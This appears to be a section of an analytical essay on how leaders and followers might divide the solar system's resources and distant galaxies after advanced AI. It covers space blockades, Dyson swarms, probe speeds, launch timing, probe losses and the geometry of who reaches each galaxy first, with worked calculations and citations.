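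Anti-satellite weapons already exist. Salter (2026) notes in *The tragedy of the orbital commons* that Russia blew up one of its own satellites at an altitude of 485 kilometres, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces. A country with many satellites would hesitate to do this on a large scale, but a follower about to lose access to space anyway would have less reason to hold back.

A rival could threaten war well before the leader finished its interceptor system. Interceptors able to destroy a rocket bound for the Moon might also destroy a nuclear missile, so the rival could see them as an attempt to remove its nuclear deterrent, whatever the leader said about settling space. The rival could demand that the leader stop building them or share what it hoped to take.

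### How likely is a decisive lock-out?

Stone and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into three cases.

| Case | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The balance of power in space reflects the one on Earth | about 10% |
| Serious | Growth in space gives the first mover a big lead, and lock-out adds a little to it, but a well-resourced follower could still recover | about 85% |
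| Decisive | Hard lock-out gives the first mover a decisive strategic advantage | about 5% |

Most of the danger in the serious case therefore comes from growth, and soft or hard lock-out makes a limited difference. The space industry is about 0.6% of the world economy, but it has much more room to expand than industry on Earth.

To make its lead decisive, the leader has to maintain the blockade while building a space industry that can eventually outgrow the whole world. Meanwhile, the follower would also have advanced AI and could use it to design better rockets and ways to attack satellites. The leader's young industry would have to survive any fighting and stay supplied. It might depend on shipments from Earth at first, and the follower could also attack the leader's launch sites.

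The 5% estimate is for complete domination, but a leader might take most of the galaxies with less. Suppose a blockade holds for ten years and then collapses, and the follower's economy later catches up. By the study's standard, the lead was recoverable. But if whoever arrives first keeps what it reaches, ten extra years could be enough for the leader to launch its probes first, and the follower would recover too late. The blockade would change the result only if the follower would otherwise have launched first, or soon enough after the leader to overtake it with faster probes.

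A leader also has to decide whether trying to keep its rivals on Earth is worthwhile. In *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, written for RAND, McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas argue that discussions of first-mover advantage in space often compare the wrong things. A country may be far ahead of its rival and still lose by moving first. It should compare what it can expect if it moves with what it can expect if it waits, which depends on how the rival is likely to react.

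They distinguish four kinds of first move by what the mover does and how long the move takes to achieve its aim: investing in a new capability (years to decades), revealing a secret one (months to years), moving forces into position (days to months) and using them (hours to days). A hard lock-out could involve all four, and a rival would learn something at each stage. After the United States revealed its stealth aircraft in 1980, Russia and China developed similar aircraft and ways to reduce the benefits of stealth, although they might have done so anyway. Armed forces have also learned to jam satellite navigation, which the United States developed first.

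McClintock and colleagues argue that the value of moving first depends on the kind of move, its purpose, how long the advantage lasts and how the rival sees it. Rivals would also react differently. Russia depends less on space than the United States does, so it has less to lose from fighting there. China's growing use of satellites gives it more reason for restraint.

By this test, a leader with most of the world's rockets and a fast-growing space industry has a lot to lose by shooting down a rival's spacecraft. It could wait and keep much of its lead without risking a nuclear war. A leader would gain more from a blockade if it expected the rival to overtake it soon, or if it believed a few years' delay would decide who owned billions of galaxies.

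Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. It already has different weapons in orbit, which it confirmed in September 2026 after decades of deliberate ambiguity, Salter reports. The Space Force said these weapons could disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's capabilities. They are still far from a system that could stop a large country's launches. But a future government could decide to use whatever an earlier one had built only as a deterrent.

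### The Sun first or the stars first?

A leader might also shut rivals out from further away by controlling the Sun's energy. In one argument for this, two actors want to settle other stars. The first sends a craft straight to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, about 4.4 light years away. There it mines asteroids, builds a Dyson swarm and uses the swarm's energy to launch more craft. The second actor builds its first swarm around the Sun and launches afterwards.

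The traveller has chosen the slower plan. Without a swarm, it has much less energy for the launch, and a conventional rocket would struggle to make the journey in much less than 100 years. If the two actors start with identical equipment and industry doubles every five years in both places, a century in transit leaves the traveller 20 doublings behind the builder, a factor of about a million. If industry doubles every year, the builder can go from present human energy use to the Sun's whole output in 45 years, before the traveller is halfway there.

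The builder could then overtake the traveller. A probe moving at half the speed of light would reach Alpha Centauri in less than nine years, so it could leave 91 years after the traveller and still arrive first.

Lasers in the solar system could push the traveller's craft much faster, as the Breakthrough Starshot project proposed for very small probes, but the lasers would have to stay behind, where the builder could reach them. The builder could then stop the beam early and keep the craft from reaching its planned speed. If the craft also relied on a beam to slow down, the builder could shut that beam off when the craft was nearly there, and it would fly past its destination.

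On this argument, even a partial Dyson swarm would give its owner enough energy to stop everyone else from traveling to other stars, probably with lasers or projectiles. Control of the galaxies would then be decided within the solar system, and an early mission to another star would be a waste of effort.

The comparison is convincing about where to build first, but the claim about denial assumes that only one actor has a swarm. Suppose the leader has 99.9% of the Sun's output and the follower has the other 0.1%. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures of 40 launches to each of 4.13 billion galaxies give about 165 billion probes. If each probe weighed a kilogram, including the fuel for braking, accelerating them all to 99% of the speed of light would take about 9 × 10²⁸ joules. The follower could collect that much energy in under three days. If only 1% of the collected energy went into the probes'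 motion, collecting enough would take about nine months.

The leader could have 999 times as much energy as the follower and still fail to keep it from leaving. Heavier probes would take longer, but a follower that only wanted to reach some of the galaxies could send fewer. To stop it, the leader would have to destroy the follower's collectors or launchers, or hit the probes on their way out.

Nobody knows whether the leader could keep its rivals from leaving Earth. Light travels from the Sun to Earth in eight minutes, so a laser attack within the inner solar system could arrive with almost no warning. But a swarm consists of a great many separate collectors, and the attacker would have to disable most of them. Launchers may be easier targets if they are large and few. An actor with 999 times the energy of its rival could miss many times and keep firing, but with equal shares the follower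 could mount the same attacks on the leader.

If the leader and a rival can each destroy the other's launchers, neither can safely send probes without the other's consent, and each may be tempted to attack first. If neither can destroy the other's launchers, both will launch. The leader's extra energy will then help it reach the galaxies first only if it lets the leader launch sooner or send faster probes.

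## If everyone launches from the solar system, who reaches each galaxy first?

Suppose neither side can stop the other from launching, and both send their probes from the solar system. The leader launches at speed v, and the follower launches at the same speed a time Δ later. When the leader's probes have been travelling for a time t, they have covered a distance vt. The follower's have covered v(t − Δ), so they trail by

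vt − v(t − Δ) = vΔ.

The gap doesn't depend on t, so it is the same after a billion years as after a century. It is also the same in every direction because both sides set out from the same place, so even a follower one day behind reaches every galaxy a day too late.

The expansion of space doesn't let the follower catch up. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates a probe's distance on the comoving grid with the same sum that gives light's reach, using the probe's speed v in place of c. The sum is the same for the leader and the follower, except that the follower's starts Δ later. The follower therefore stays behind by the distance the leader covers during that delay, which is about vΔ because space hardly stretches in a few years. If the probes coast, the follower recovers part of this gap, because the expansion has had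 less time to slow its probes down. It recovers roughly half at low speeds and much less near the speed of light.

Launching one day earlier gives the leader every galaxy, but only if it aims at all of them, its probes are at least as fast as the follower's, at least one probe survives the trip to each galaxy, and whoever lands first keeps what it reaches. Under those conditions, a ten-year lead wins no more than a one-day lead. Two rivals who expect a close finish could each go from nothing to everything by launching slightly earlier, which is why the prize looks winner-takes-all. By contrast, if industrial output doubles every month, a one-day lead in industry makes the leader only about 2% larger than the follower.

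### How much faster would the follower need to be?

A faster follower starts behind and gains ground throughout the journey. If the leader travels at v₁ and the follower at v₂, they arrive together at a distance d where d/v₁ = Δ + d/v₂. Solving for d gives

d = Δ × v₁v₂ / (v₂ − v₁).

The leader is first everywhere inside a ball of this radius, and the follower is first everywhere beyond it.

| Leader's speed (share of light speed) | Follower's speed | Radius of the leader's ball for each year of lead |
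|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1.3 light years |
| 80% | 99% | 4.2 light years |
| 99% | 99.9% | 110 light years |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 1,110 light years |

A ball with a radius of 110 light years contains less than a millionth of the Milky Way's stars and no other galaxies. A leader travelling at 99% of light speed would need a head start of about 23,000 years to reach Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away, before a follower travelling at 99.9%. The formula assumes that space isn't expanding, which makes almost no difference over a few hundred light years. It also works for much longer journeys if the probes maintain their speed, the distances are comoving, and the lead is short compared with billions of years.

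In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) uses the same relation to ask how long a delay is worth accepting. Over a journey of a billion light years, an increase in speed of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. A leader with very slightly worse engines could therefore launch first and still lose nearly all of the distant galaxies.

A faster probe takes more energy to launch, partly because it needs a heavier rocket to stop. With Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter rocket, a probe carrying a 30-gram payload weighs 3.2 kilograms if it travels at 99% of light speed and about 24 kilograms at 99.9%. Launching the heavier probe, including making its fuel, takes roughly 25 times as much energy. An actor with a large share of the Sun's output could supply that.

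Dust may be a tighter limit. At higher speeds, smaller grains become dangerous, and smaller grains are more common. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, about one probe in 31 survives the longest trips at 99% of light speed. If the model is extended to 99.9%, fewer than one in 10,000 survives. Gas is also a problem, at least inside galaxies. Sandberg calculates that gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, although a long, thin probe could go faster.

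If both sides can build probes that travel at the highest safe speed, neither can overtake the other, so whichever side launches toward a galaxy first gets there first. The lead that matters is how much sooner the leader can launch at that speed, which may be quite different from how much sooner it built AGI.

### Is it better to launch early or wait?

Researchers planning missions to nearby stars have a similar problem even without a rival. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) describes an "incessant obsolescence postulate" that whenever someone launches a probe, a later one will arrive before it. It also points out that this can't stay true forever.

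A probe launched after a wait of t years arrives t + d/v(t) years from now, where d is the distance and v(t) is the speed available at launch. Waiting another year makes sense if it shortens the journey by more than a year. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) compared an 1804 steam locomotive with the Voyager 1 spacecraft and estimated that top speeds rose by about 4.7% a year, doubling every 15 years. If speeds keep growing at that rate, nobody gains by waiting once the journey would take less than about 22 years. For a small probe to Alpha Centauri, Heller found that waiting no longer helps once the probe can travel at 19.6% of the speed of light.

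A journey to another galaxy takes millions or billions of years, so even tiny improvements in speed are worth waiting for. If the launch energy available per kilogram doubled every year, a probe travelling a billion light-years would arrive sooner by waiting to launch until its speed could be within one part in a billion of light speed. Dust or heat would almost certainly limit its speed well before then.

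The speed an actor gains by waiting also depends on the kind of ship it builds. Project Daedalus, a British design study from the 1970s, described a 54,000-tonne ship that would carry a 500-tonne payload at 12% of light speed, with no way to stop. If it used half of that speed change for braking, it could travel at 6%. A rocket's speed rises with the logarithm of its starting mass, so each doubling of that mass adds only about 0.9% of light speed.

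Suppose an economy doubles every year and puts all its growth into a larger ship. Waiting one year cuts the trip to Alpha Centauri from 73 years to 64. After 15 years the ship weighs nearly 2 billion tonnes, travels at 19% of light speed and arrives 38 years after the waiting began. Waiting longer than that saves almost nothing. Exponential growth in the ship's mass raises its speed only linearly. A ship of this type that could reach 80% of light speed and stop would have to weigh more than the Milky Way.

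Launchers that stay in the solar system avoid much of this problem, because the probe carries only the fuel for braking. With the antimatter probe, doubling the energy used on each one raises its speed from 99% to about 99.4% of the speed of light. If the doubling takes a year, the later probe passes the earlier one after roughly 250 light years. Waiting that year would therefore mean losing some nearby stars but reaching every other galaxy first.

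But the leader can wait too. If both sides make the same improvements in the same order, with the follower Δ behind, the leader's earliest possible arrival at each galaxy is exactly Δ before the follower's, however quickly speeds improve. The follower can get ahead only if it copies the leader's designs in less time than Δ, puts more energy into each probe, or keeps improving its probes after the leader has launched and stopped improving its own. The leader can protect itself against the last of these by sending another wave whenever its probes get significantly better.

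Sandberg considers two groups that start at the same place and time with different amounts of energy. The richer group can send probes of the same mass to the same galaxies faster, so it reaches all of them first. The poorer group might respond by choosing fewer targets. With a tenth of its rival's energy, it could aim at one galaxy in a hundred and use ten times as much energy as its rival on each. Its antimatter probes would travel at about 99.8% of light speed instead of 99%, and it would reach nearly all its chosen galaxies first if the faster probes survived. If the richer group found out in time, it could redirect its own energy to the same targets. Sandberg therefore thinks the poorer group might do best by launching early and in secret.

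A group with fewer resources could also gather energy along the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources sends probes at 83% of light speed to a target 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. A group limited to 55% of light speed would need 361 years to go there directly. If it instead spends between 7 and 40 years collecting resources nearby and then travels faster, it can arrive after 214 years.

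The shortest version of that plan is hard to believe, because in seven years at 55% of light speed the probes wouldn't have reached Alpha Centauri. The example treats resources as spread evenly through space and leaves out the time needed to put them to use. Sandberg estimates that time at about 40 years and acknowledges that it would limit the strategy. The delay would take up the whole window in a 200-light-year race, but would hardly matter in a race of millions of light years. For the plan to work, the richer group would have to make a serious mistake, since it could have taken the nearby systems itself.

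### How long would it take to aim at every galaxy?

At equal speeds, whoever launches towards a galaxy first reaches it first, however far away it is. If a leader needs a long time to launch all its probes, a rival could launch first towards some of the remaining galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how long launching all the probes would take using the Sun's whole output, with collectors that are one-third efficient and launchers that are half efficient.

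| Launch speed and braking rocket | Probes launched | Time with 30-gram payloads | Time with 500-tonne payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, fission | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80%, fusion | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99%, antimatter | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in their paper's title is the time for the slowest of the three cases with a light payload. *Relativistic Colonization*, an EA Forum post about their proposal, treats six hours as the representative estimate and 11,400 years as the most pessimistic one. The whole difference comes from the payload, which is 30 grams in the six-hour case and 500 tonnes, nearly 17 million times as much, in the 11,400-year case.

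With light payloads, even 0.1% of the Sun's output would be enough to launch all the probes within a year. But the times in the table are based only on energy, and launching 165 billion probes in 2.3 hours would require about 20 million launches a second. At 1,000 launches a second, launching them all would take just over five years, and a leader one year ahead would have sent probes to about a fifth of the galaxies when the follower began.

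After that, the follower can aim at galaxies the leader hasn't yet targeted. Let τ be the time the leader would need to cover every galaxy by itself, and k the number of galaxies it can target for each one the follower can. The leader takes Δ/τ of the galaxies before the follower starts, and the two then divide the rest in the ratio k to 1. As long as the lead is shorter than τ,

leader's share = 1 − (1 − Δ/τ) / (1 + k).

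If both sides can launch 1,000 probes a second, the leader gets about 60% of the galaxies. If each side instead uses fusion rockets to launch 500-tonne payloads and has half of the Sun's output, a one-year lead adds only about 0.002 percentage points to the leader's 50% share. If the leader has 99.9% of the Sun's output, it gets 99.9% of the galaxies. When probes are this heavy, the date of the first launch hardly matters, and the galaxies are split in almost the same proportions as the energy.

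*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on space governance, questions whether a first mover could get everywhere first if several actors had as much energy as a Dyson swarm supplies. The first mover could do so if a useful payload weighs grams and launchers are plentiful. If the payload has to weigh hundreds of tonnes, rivals will have time to claim a large share.

To save time, a leader could aim at clusters or superclusters of galaxies and let its settlers spread out from there. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that this might cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, which would reduce 11,400 years to between 11 and 114. But if settlers needed 40 years to build industry and launch again, a follower one year behind that aimed directly at a neighbouring galaxy would arrive about 39 years before them. A follower could do much the same inside a galaxy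 by landing near stars that the leader's settlers hadn't reached.

The leader also has to want galaxies it may never hear from. Olson calculates that if settlement spreads at close to the speed of light, seven eighths of the final volume will be settled too late for any signal to reach home. A leader that wanted resources only to protect or improve its home galaxy would gain nothing from settling that region. If it stopped at the boundary, a follower that valued distant settlements for their own sake could claim the rest.

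A leader might still claim distant galaxies to keep others out. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group worried about people escaping its control could send "police probes" to most of the universe, even if it had no other use for the territory. With light payloads this would take few resources, so a leader's indifference to distant galaxies doesn't guarantee that any will be left for others.

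### What happens when probes are lost?

On the longest journeys, where one antimatter probe in 31 survives, Armstrong and Sandberg's allowance of 40 per galaxy gives an average of 1.3 arrivals, which is less reassuring than it sounds. If each probe's fate is independent of the others', the chance of losing all 40 is

(1 − 1/31)⁴⁰ ≈ 27%.

The leader is much less likely to miss nearer galaxies. Averaged over the whole reachable volume, with dust spread evenly, it misses about 9% of galaxies. A follower that sends 40 probes of its own to each galaxy, at the same speed, gets about 7% of all the galaxies, or some 300 million. It gets these no matter how late it launches, as long as it can still reach them and the leader hasn't already done so from nearby galaxies.

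The leader could prevent most of this by sending more probes at the start. About 140 would give it a 99% chance of reaching even the farthest galaxy, and sending that many to every galaxy would take about eight hours of the Sun's output instead of 2.3. Sandberg compares extra probes to lottery tickets once neither side can go any faster, but a late follower would get a galaxy only if all the leader's probes to it had failed.

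Waiting to find out which probes have failed is a poor alternative. The leader would have to allow time for the probe to arrive and for its signal to return, and a replacement would then have to make the whole trip again. Applying Olson's limit to all three legs shows that, even near the speed of light, the leader could replace lost probes in only about 1/27 of the reachable volume. The leader's settlers in neighbouring galaxies could respond much sooner, but a follower a year behind would probably still beat them.

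Extra copies don't help if all the probes share a fault. A machine that has to restart after billions of years might fail because of a design error that no test on Earth could reveal. If only the leader's probes had the error, the follower would get everything. A leader could reduce this risk by sending several different designs or by testing for longer, though that would use up some of its lead.

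Estimates of intergalactic dust are also uncertain. With ten times as many large grains, only about one probe in 700 trillion would survive the longest trip at 99% of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg say that even getting beyond the Local Group would become difficult. Slower or better-shielded probes might still make it. Shorter hops would also help, but the winner would then depend partly on who could rebuild and relaunch faster at each stop.

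Dust is much thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, so launching directly from the Sun to the rest of the universe might be impossible. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using a few staging points several thousand light years outside the galaxy. They consider the extra time negligible on a cosmic scale, but building those bases would take far longer than a lead of months. A follower that built more quickly could overtake the leader there, and if the two sides used different bases, they would no longer be launching from the same place.

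### How the shares change with the assumptions

In every row below, the leader launches one year before the follower, and whoever lands first in a galaxy keeps it.

| Assumptions | Leader's share of galaxies | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speeds, light payloads, plenty of launchers, no losses | All | None |
| Leader at 99% of light speed, follower at 99.9%, no losses | Almost none | Almost all |
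| Equal speeds, but the follower has a tenth of the leader's energy and secretly puts it all into 1% of the galaxies | 99% | 1% |
| Equal speeds of 99%, with 40 probes per galaxy and independent losses | 91% | 7%, with the rest reached by neither |
| Equal speeds and launch rates, with each side needing about five years to cover every galaxy | 60% | 40% |
| Equal speeds, 500-tonne payloads, Sun's output split equally | Just over 50% | Just under 50% |
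| Equal speeds, 500-tonne payloads, leader has 99.9% of the Sun's output | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Equal speeds near that of light, leader ignores galaxies that could never signal home | About 13% | About 87% |

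## How is space divided when launchers start from different places?

If both sides launch from the solar system at the same speed, the leader reaches every galaxy first, because neither side starts closer to any of them. A follower that launches from somewhere else would start closer to some galaxies, and it could reach those first even if it launches later.

Suppose the two origins are a distance D apart. The leader launches first, the follower launches a time Δ later, and both travel at speed v. A star lies at distance r₁ from the leader's origin and r₂ from the follower's. The leader's probe arrives after a time r₁/v, and the follower's arrives after Δ + r₂/v. The leader is therefore first wherever

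r₁ − r₂ < vΔ.

The right-hand side is the distance the leader's probes have covered by the time the follower launches. Without a lead, the boundary would be a flat plane halfway between the origins. A lead pushes it towards the follower and bends it around the follower's origin into a hyperboloid, a surface shaped like a bowl that keeps widening. On the line between the origins, r₁ + r₂ = D, so the boundary crosses at

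r₁ = (D + vΔ)/2,

which is vΔ/2 beyond the midpoint.

Far from both origins, the bowl is almost exactly a cone, and only a galaxy's direction matters. Let θ be the angle between that direction and the line from the leader's origin through the follower's. The follower is closer to the galaxy by about D cos θ, so it arrives first if D cos θ is greater than vΔ. A cone with half-angle θ covers a fraction (1 − cos θ)/2 of the sky, which gives

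follower's share = (1 − vΔ/D)/2.

The follower's share is half when there is no lead. It falls steadily as the lead grows and reaches zero when vΔ = D, because the leader's probes then arrive at the follower's launch site just as the follower is ready to launch.

The table gives the result for a one-year lead when both sides travel at 99% of light speed.

| Launch origins | Distance apart | Follower's share of distant galaxies | Lead that would leave the follower with nothing |
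|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and Mars | 3 to 22 light minutes | None | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Two neighbouring stars | 4 light years | 38% | 4 years |
| The Milky Way and Andromeda | 2.5 million light years | 49.99998% | 2.5 million years |

A settlement on Mars with its own launchers would be hardly better off than a rival on Earth. The two planets would each get part of the sky only if they launched at almost the same time. If they were 20 light minutes apart and the leader launched ten minutes early, the follower would get about a quarter of the sky.

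Between neighbouring stars, a one-year lead matters a good deal but doesn't give the leader everything. Slower travel helps the follower here, because the leader covers less ground before the follower starts. At half the speed of light, the follower's share rises from 38% to 44%. Between neighbouring galaxies, a one-year lead makes almost no difference.

If the speeds differ, the faster side's territory eventually surrounds the slower side's. Suppose two sides start 4 light years apart. The leader launches one year earlier and travels at 99% of light speed, while the follower travels at 99.9%. The leader would get first only to places in a region that extends at most about 550 light years from its origin, and the follower would be first everywhere else.

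Materials scientists use the same rule to describe how crystals fill a solid. *A simple and fast algorithm for computing discrete Voronoi, Johnson-Mehl or Laguerre diagrams* (Moulinec, 2022) describes crystals that each start at their own place and time, grow at the same speed, and keep the points they reach first. If they all start together, every point goes to the crystal that started nearest to it, a pattern called a Voronoi division. The rule works for any number of starting points, so it can also be used when each side has several.

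### Could a follower escape to another star?

Both sides begin on Earth, so a follower has to travel to any distant starting point before it can launch from there. Suppose it can't compete in the solar system and secretly sends a ship to Wolf 359, a faint star 7.9 light years from Earth. The leader settles other stars at similar distances, such as Lalande 21185, which is about 4 light years from Wolf 359. If the two sides arrive together and build equally fast, the follower will be first to reach the stars closer to Wolf 359, such as Ross 154, which is 15.1 light years from Wolf 359 and 16.0 from Lalande 21185.

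But Ross 154 is only 9.7 light years from the Sun, and the leader can send a probe straight there. The follower's route through Wolf 359 is 23 light years long. At half the speed of light, the leader's probe would arrive after 19 years and the follower's after 46, plus the time the follower spent building launchers at Wolf 359.

The same is true of any other target, because two sides of a triangle together are never shorter than the third. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer direct flights partly because a zig-zag course between stars or galaxies takes longer than a straight one. The sky-share formula gives the same result. If the follower leaves the Sun after the leader has started launching, it needs at least D/v to reach its base, so vΔ is at least D by then and the follower's share is zero. At equal speed, the follower can never gain by stopping at a base if the leader has already sent direct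 probes to the same targets.

The escape could work if the follower left well before the leader launched anything. Suppose its ship leaves for Wolf 359 at half the speed of light, 50 years before the leader's first launch, and its machines take 40 years to build launchers there. Its head start then exceeds the building time by ten years, which would win it about 32% of the sky at equal probe speeds. But with enough energy at the start, it could have launched directly from the Sun 50 years before the leader and taken everything.

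A base is more useful against a leader that spreads star by star. If the leader travels 8 light years at half the speed of light, then builds for 40 years before travelling again, each step takes 56 years and its frontier advances at only 14% of light speed. A follower at Wolf 359 that launched directly at distant stars could soon get ahead of that frontier.

The leader could prevent this with fairly little energy. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching an antimatter probe at each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars would take about three and a half hours of the Sun's output. Dust would destroy many of the probes, so the leader would need spares, better shielding or lower speeds. It wouldn't need to know where the follower had gone, because its own probes would already be heading to every star the follower might use next.

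Dust may also force both sides to launch from staging points outside the Milky Way. Suppose these are 10,000 light years apart, and the leader's is ready one year earlier. If both sides travel at 99% of light speed, the follower would get 49.995% of the sky, and still 49.8% if the leader's were ready 40 years earlier. The leader could get a larger share by building staging points on several sides of the galaxy, so that the follower's would be closest in fewer directions.

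### Who gets which stars inside a galaxy?

A probe lands at one star, and settlement has to spread from there to the rest of the galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a second actor that lands far from the first may reach many of the stars before the first does. A lead of one day is enough to secure a whole galaxy if the first actor to land keeps all of it, including the stars it hasn't reached.

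The leader might land at one star and the follower a year later at another, 10,000 light years away. Both would then build industry and send out more probes at the same speed. Even if those probes travelled almost as fast as light, the one-year lead would move the boundary between their territories by only half a light year. If the boundary ran right across a galaxy like the Milky Way, the shift would change who owns a few million stars, or roughly one in 100,000. If the probes travelled at 10% of light speed, the boundary would move by a twentieth of a light year.

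Differences in building time matter just as little. Suppose the leader's machines take 40 years to start launching probes and the follower's take 38. A follower that lands a year after the leader is then ready to launch a year before it. This again moves the boundary by at most half a light year. A leader that landed at the centre of a galaxy like ours would need a lead of about 50,000 years to fill it before the follower arrived, even if the leader's settlers spread at nearly the speed of light.

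The position of each landing point matters much more. A probe from Earth reaches the near side of a galaxy before the far side. If the leader lands 10,000 light years closer to Earth than the follower does, its settlers have about 10,000 extra years to spread. If they spread as fast as the probes travelled between galaxies, the boundary would move by 5,000 light years. The follower could gain the same advantage by landing on the near side, even if it launched a year after the leader.

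With several landing points on each side, the shares depend mainly on how many each has. Redenbach and Jung (2025), in *Random Tessellations*, treat head starts as extra weights on the starting points. When the head starts are negligible and the points are random, the average volume around each point is simply the total volume divided by the number of points. Stars are more crowded near the centre of a galaxy, but symmetry gives the same result for them. If both sides choose landing points by the same random rule, each point has the same expected number of stars. With m landing points for the leader and n for the follower,

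follower's average share = n / (m + n).

A follower with one landing point in a galaxy where the leader has three would get a quarter of that galaxy on average. Its share of a particular galaxy might be much larger or smaller, but the differences would largely cancel out over billions of galaxies.

This changes the value of the spares among the 40 probes that Armstrong and Sandberg would send to each galaxy. On the shorter trips, several of the 40 would often survive, and each survivor could land at a different star. If both sides send 40 probes to each galaxy and keep the stars they reach first, each side gets about 49% of the total, and the remaining 2% is in galaxies where neither has a survivor. If the first side to land in a galaxy kept all of it, a leader one year ahead would get 91%.

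The leader can win more of each galaxy by sending more probes. If it sends ten times as many as the follower, its share rises to about ten elevenths. A leader with much more energy and launch capacity would therefore still take most of the stars, but launching a year early would add almost nothing.

Moving second can be an advantage in the game analysed by Fekete and Meijer in *The One-Round Voronoi Game Replayed*. Two players divide a rectangle. The first player places all its points, then the second places the same number, and each wins the area closest to its own points. With one point each, the first player wins. With three or more points each, the second player can always win more than half the area, unless the rectangle is too narrow. For three points each, the rectangle's width has to be more than about 47% of its length.

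A galaxy isn't a rectangle, and a follower could use this strategy only if it knew where the leader would land. It probably couldn't learn that by watching the launches. A galaxy 100,000 light years across and a billion light years away spans less than a hundredth of a degree, and the leader's probes could choose their landing stars near the end of the trip. They could also choose at random, so that even the leader wouldn't know in advance.

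### What if probes multiply before they land?

The post *Relativistic Colonization* suggests that a probe could collect material and copy itself on the way to a galaxy, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would be inactive for almost the whole journey. The copies would fan out through a cone-shaped region and arrive throughout the galaxy at almost the same time, avoiding the slow spread from a single landing point.

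In the post's example, the leader sends inactive probes to every reachable galaxy at 99% of light speed. Ten thousand years later, a follower launches probes at the same speed that multiply in flight. The post gives the leader 20,000 years in the target galaxy before the follower arrives, although equal speeds would keep the gap at 10,000. Either way, the leader would have time to settle only part of a galaxy 100,000 light years across.

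If the follower launches 10,000 years after the leader and both send settlers at nearly light speed, the leader could cover a circle with a radius of about 10,000 light years. That is 4% of the area of the galaxy's disc, though it would contain a larger share of the stars if the leader had landed near the crowded centre. The follower would still reach the rest of the disc first.

Collecting material at that speed would be very hard. Gas and dust between the galaxies are almost stationary compared with the probe, so the probe has to accelerate whatever it collects. Even a perfect rocket, which turns matter entirely into light, would use up about 13 kilograms to bring one kilogram to 99% of light speed. Slowing down to gather material and then speeding up again would also take a great deal of energy. A commenter on the post raised this objection, and the post's author replied that probes might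 stop rarely enough to average more than 90% of light speed.

But a probe that averaged 90% of light speed would fall far behind one that kept going at 99%. Over 100 million light years, it would arrive about 10 million years later, giving the leader plenty of time to fill the galaxy. A probe already travelling at 99% would gain little by stopping in order to go faster afterwards. At 99.9%, it would be less than 1% faster, and a detour that made the trip 1% longer would more than cancel that gain.

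A simpler method is to pack many payloads into one probe and separate them before arrival. To cover a galaxy 100,000 light years wide from 100 million light years away, the outermost payloads would have to drift sideways at only about 0.05% of light speed. A thousand 30-gram payloads would weigh 30 kilograms, not counting the rockets to slow them down. Each could start its own settlement without collecting anything on the way.

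Both sides could do this, so the follower's share would still depend on how many payloads it sent. But if the leader could send a payload to every star, a follower one year behind would find them all taken. For a galaxy like ours, the payloads alone would weigh 7.5 million tonnes. Sandberg estimates that the reachable universe has about 10²² stars. Sending one of Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probes to each would take the Sun's whole output for about 16 million years. A leader might send payloads to every star in a few valuable galaxies, but with only the Sun's energy it couldn't do so for all galaxies within a one-year lead.

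*Relativistic Colonization* also warns that competition could waste the resources at stake. Probes that gathered fuel on the way would push the leftover matter backwards, where later arrivals would find it harder to use. The faster the first probes went, the more matter they would waste, so a race could turn a large part of the resources into rocket exhaust.

### Rivals billions of light years apart

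Alien civilisations would launch from points much farther apart than any two actors from Earth could arrange, but the same geometry applies. The physicist S. Jay Olson's *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017) models two civilisations that expand in every direction at the same speed, each keeping the galaxies it reaches first. On the comoving grid, which stretches with space, the boundary between them is again a hyperboloid. The expansion of space limits how far either can go, but it doesn't change the difference between the distances they have covered.

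Olson treats each civilisation as a smoothly growing sphere, although real settlers would have to hop from galaxy to galaxy. To test this simplification, he used 44,215 galaxies from a computer simulation of the universe and limited each hop to 60 million light years. The shortest routes were on average only 1.1% longer than straight lines. Building and relaunching would take very little time compared with the millions of years of travel between galaxies. A smooth sphere is therefore a good approximation for civilisations separated by billions of light years, but it would be useless for predicting which of two actors launching one year apart would reach a galaxy first.

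He asks what a young civilisation could still claim if it saw an older one begin to expand just as it was ready to launch its own probes. The light from the older civilisation's first launches has taken time D/c to arrive, so that is its lead. Putting Δ = D/c into the sky-share formula gives the latecomer a share of

(1 − v/c)/2.

At half the speed of light, this is 25%. At 99% of light speed, it is 0.5%, because the older civilisation's probes follow closely behind the light that revealed them.

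Higher speed also lets the latecomer travel farther, so the volume it can reach grows with the cube of v. Its final volume is therefore roughly proportional to v³(1 − v/c), which is greatest at 75% of light speed. Above that speed, the latecomer loses more from its rival's larger head start than it gains from travelling farther. Olson's fuller calculation gives almost the same answer.

The next table applies his volume formula to an older civilisation 3 billion light years away, using Ord's estimate that light can reach 20 billion galaxies.

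| Speed of both civilisations (share of light speed) | Latecomer's galaxies | Share of what it could have had alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 billion | 35% |
| 75% | 1.4 billion | 16% |
| 90% | 1.0 billion | 6% |
| 99% | 0.13 billion | 0.6% |

The latecomer would still do better with faster probes if its rival's speed stayed the same. It is worse off only because both have the same speed limit. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates of human survival*, similarly assume that all ambitious civilisations expand at about the highest practical speed. A latecomer with better probes than its rival could do much better than the table suggests.

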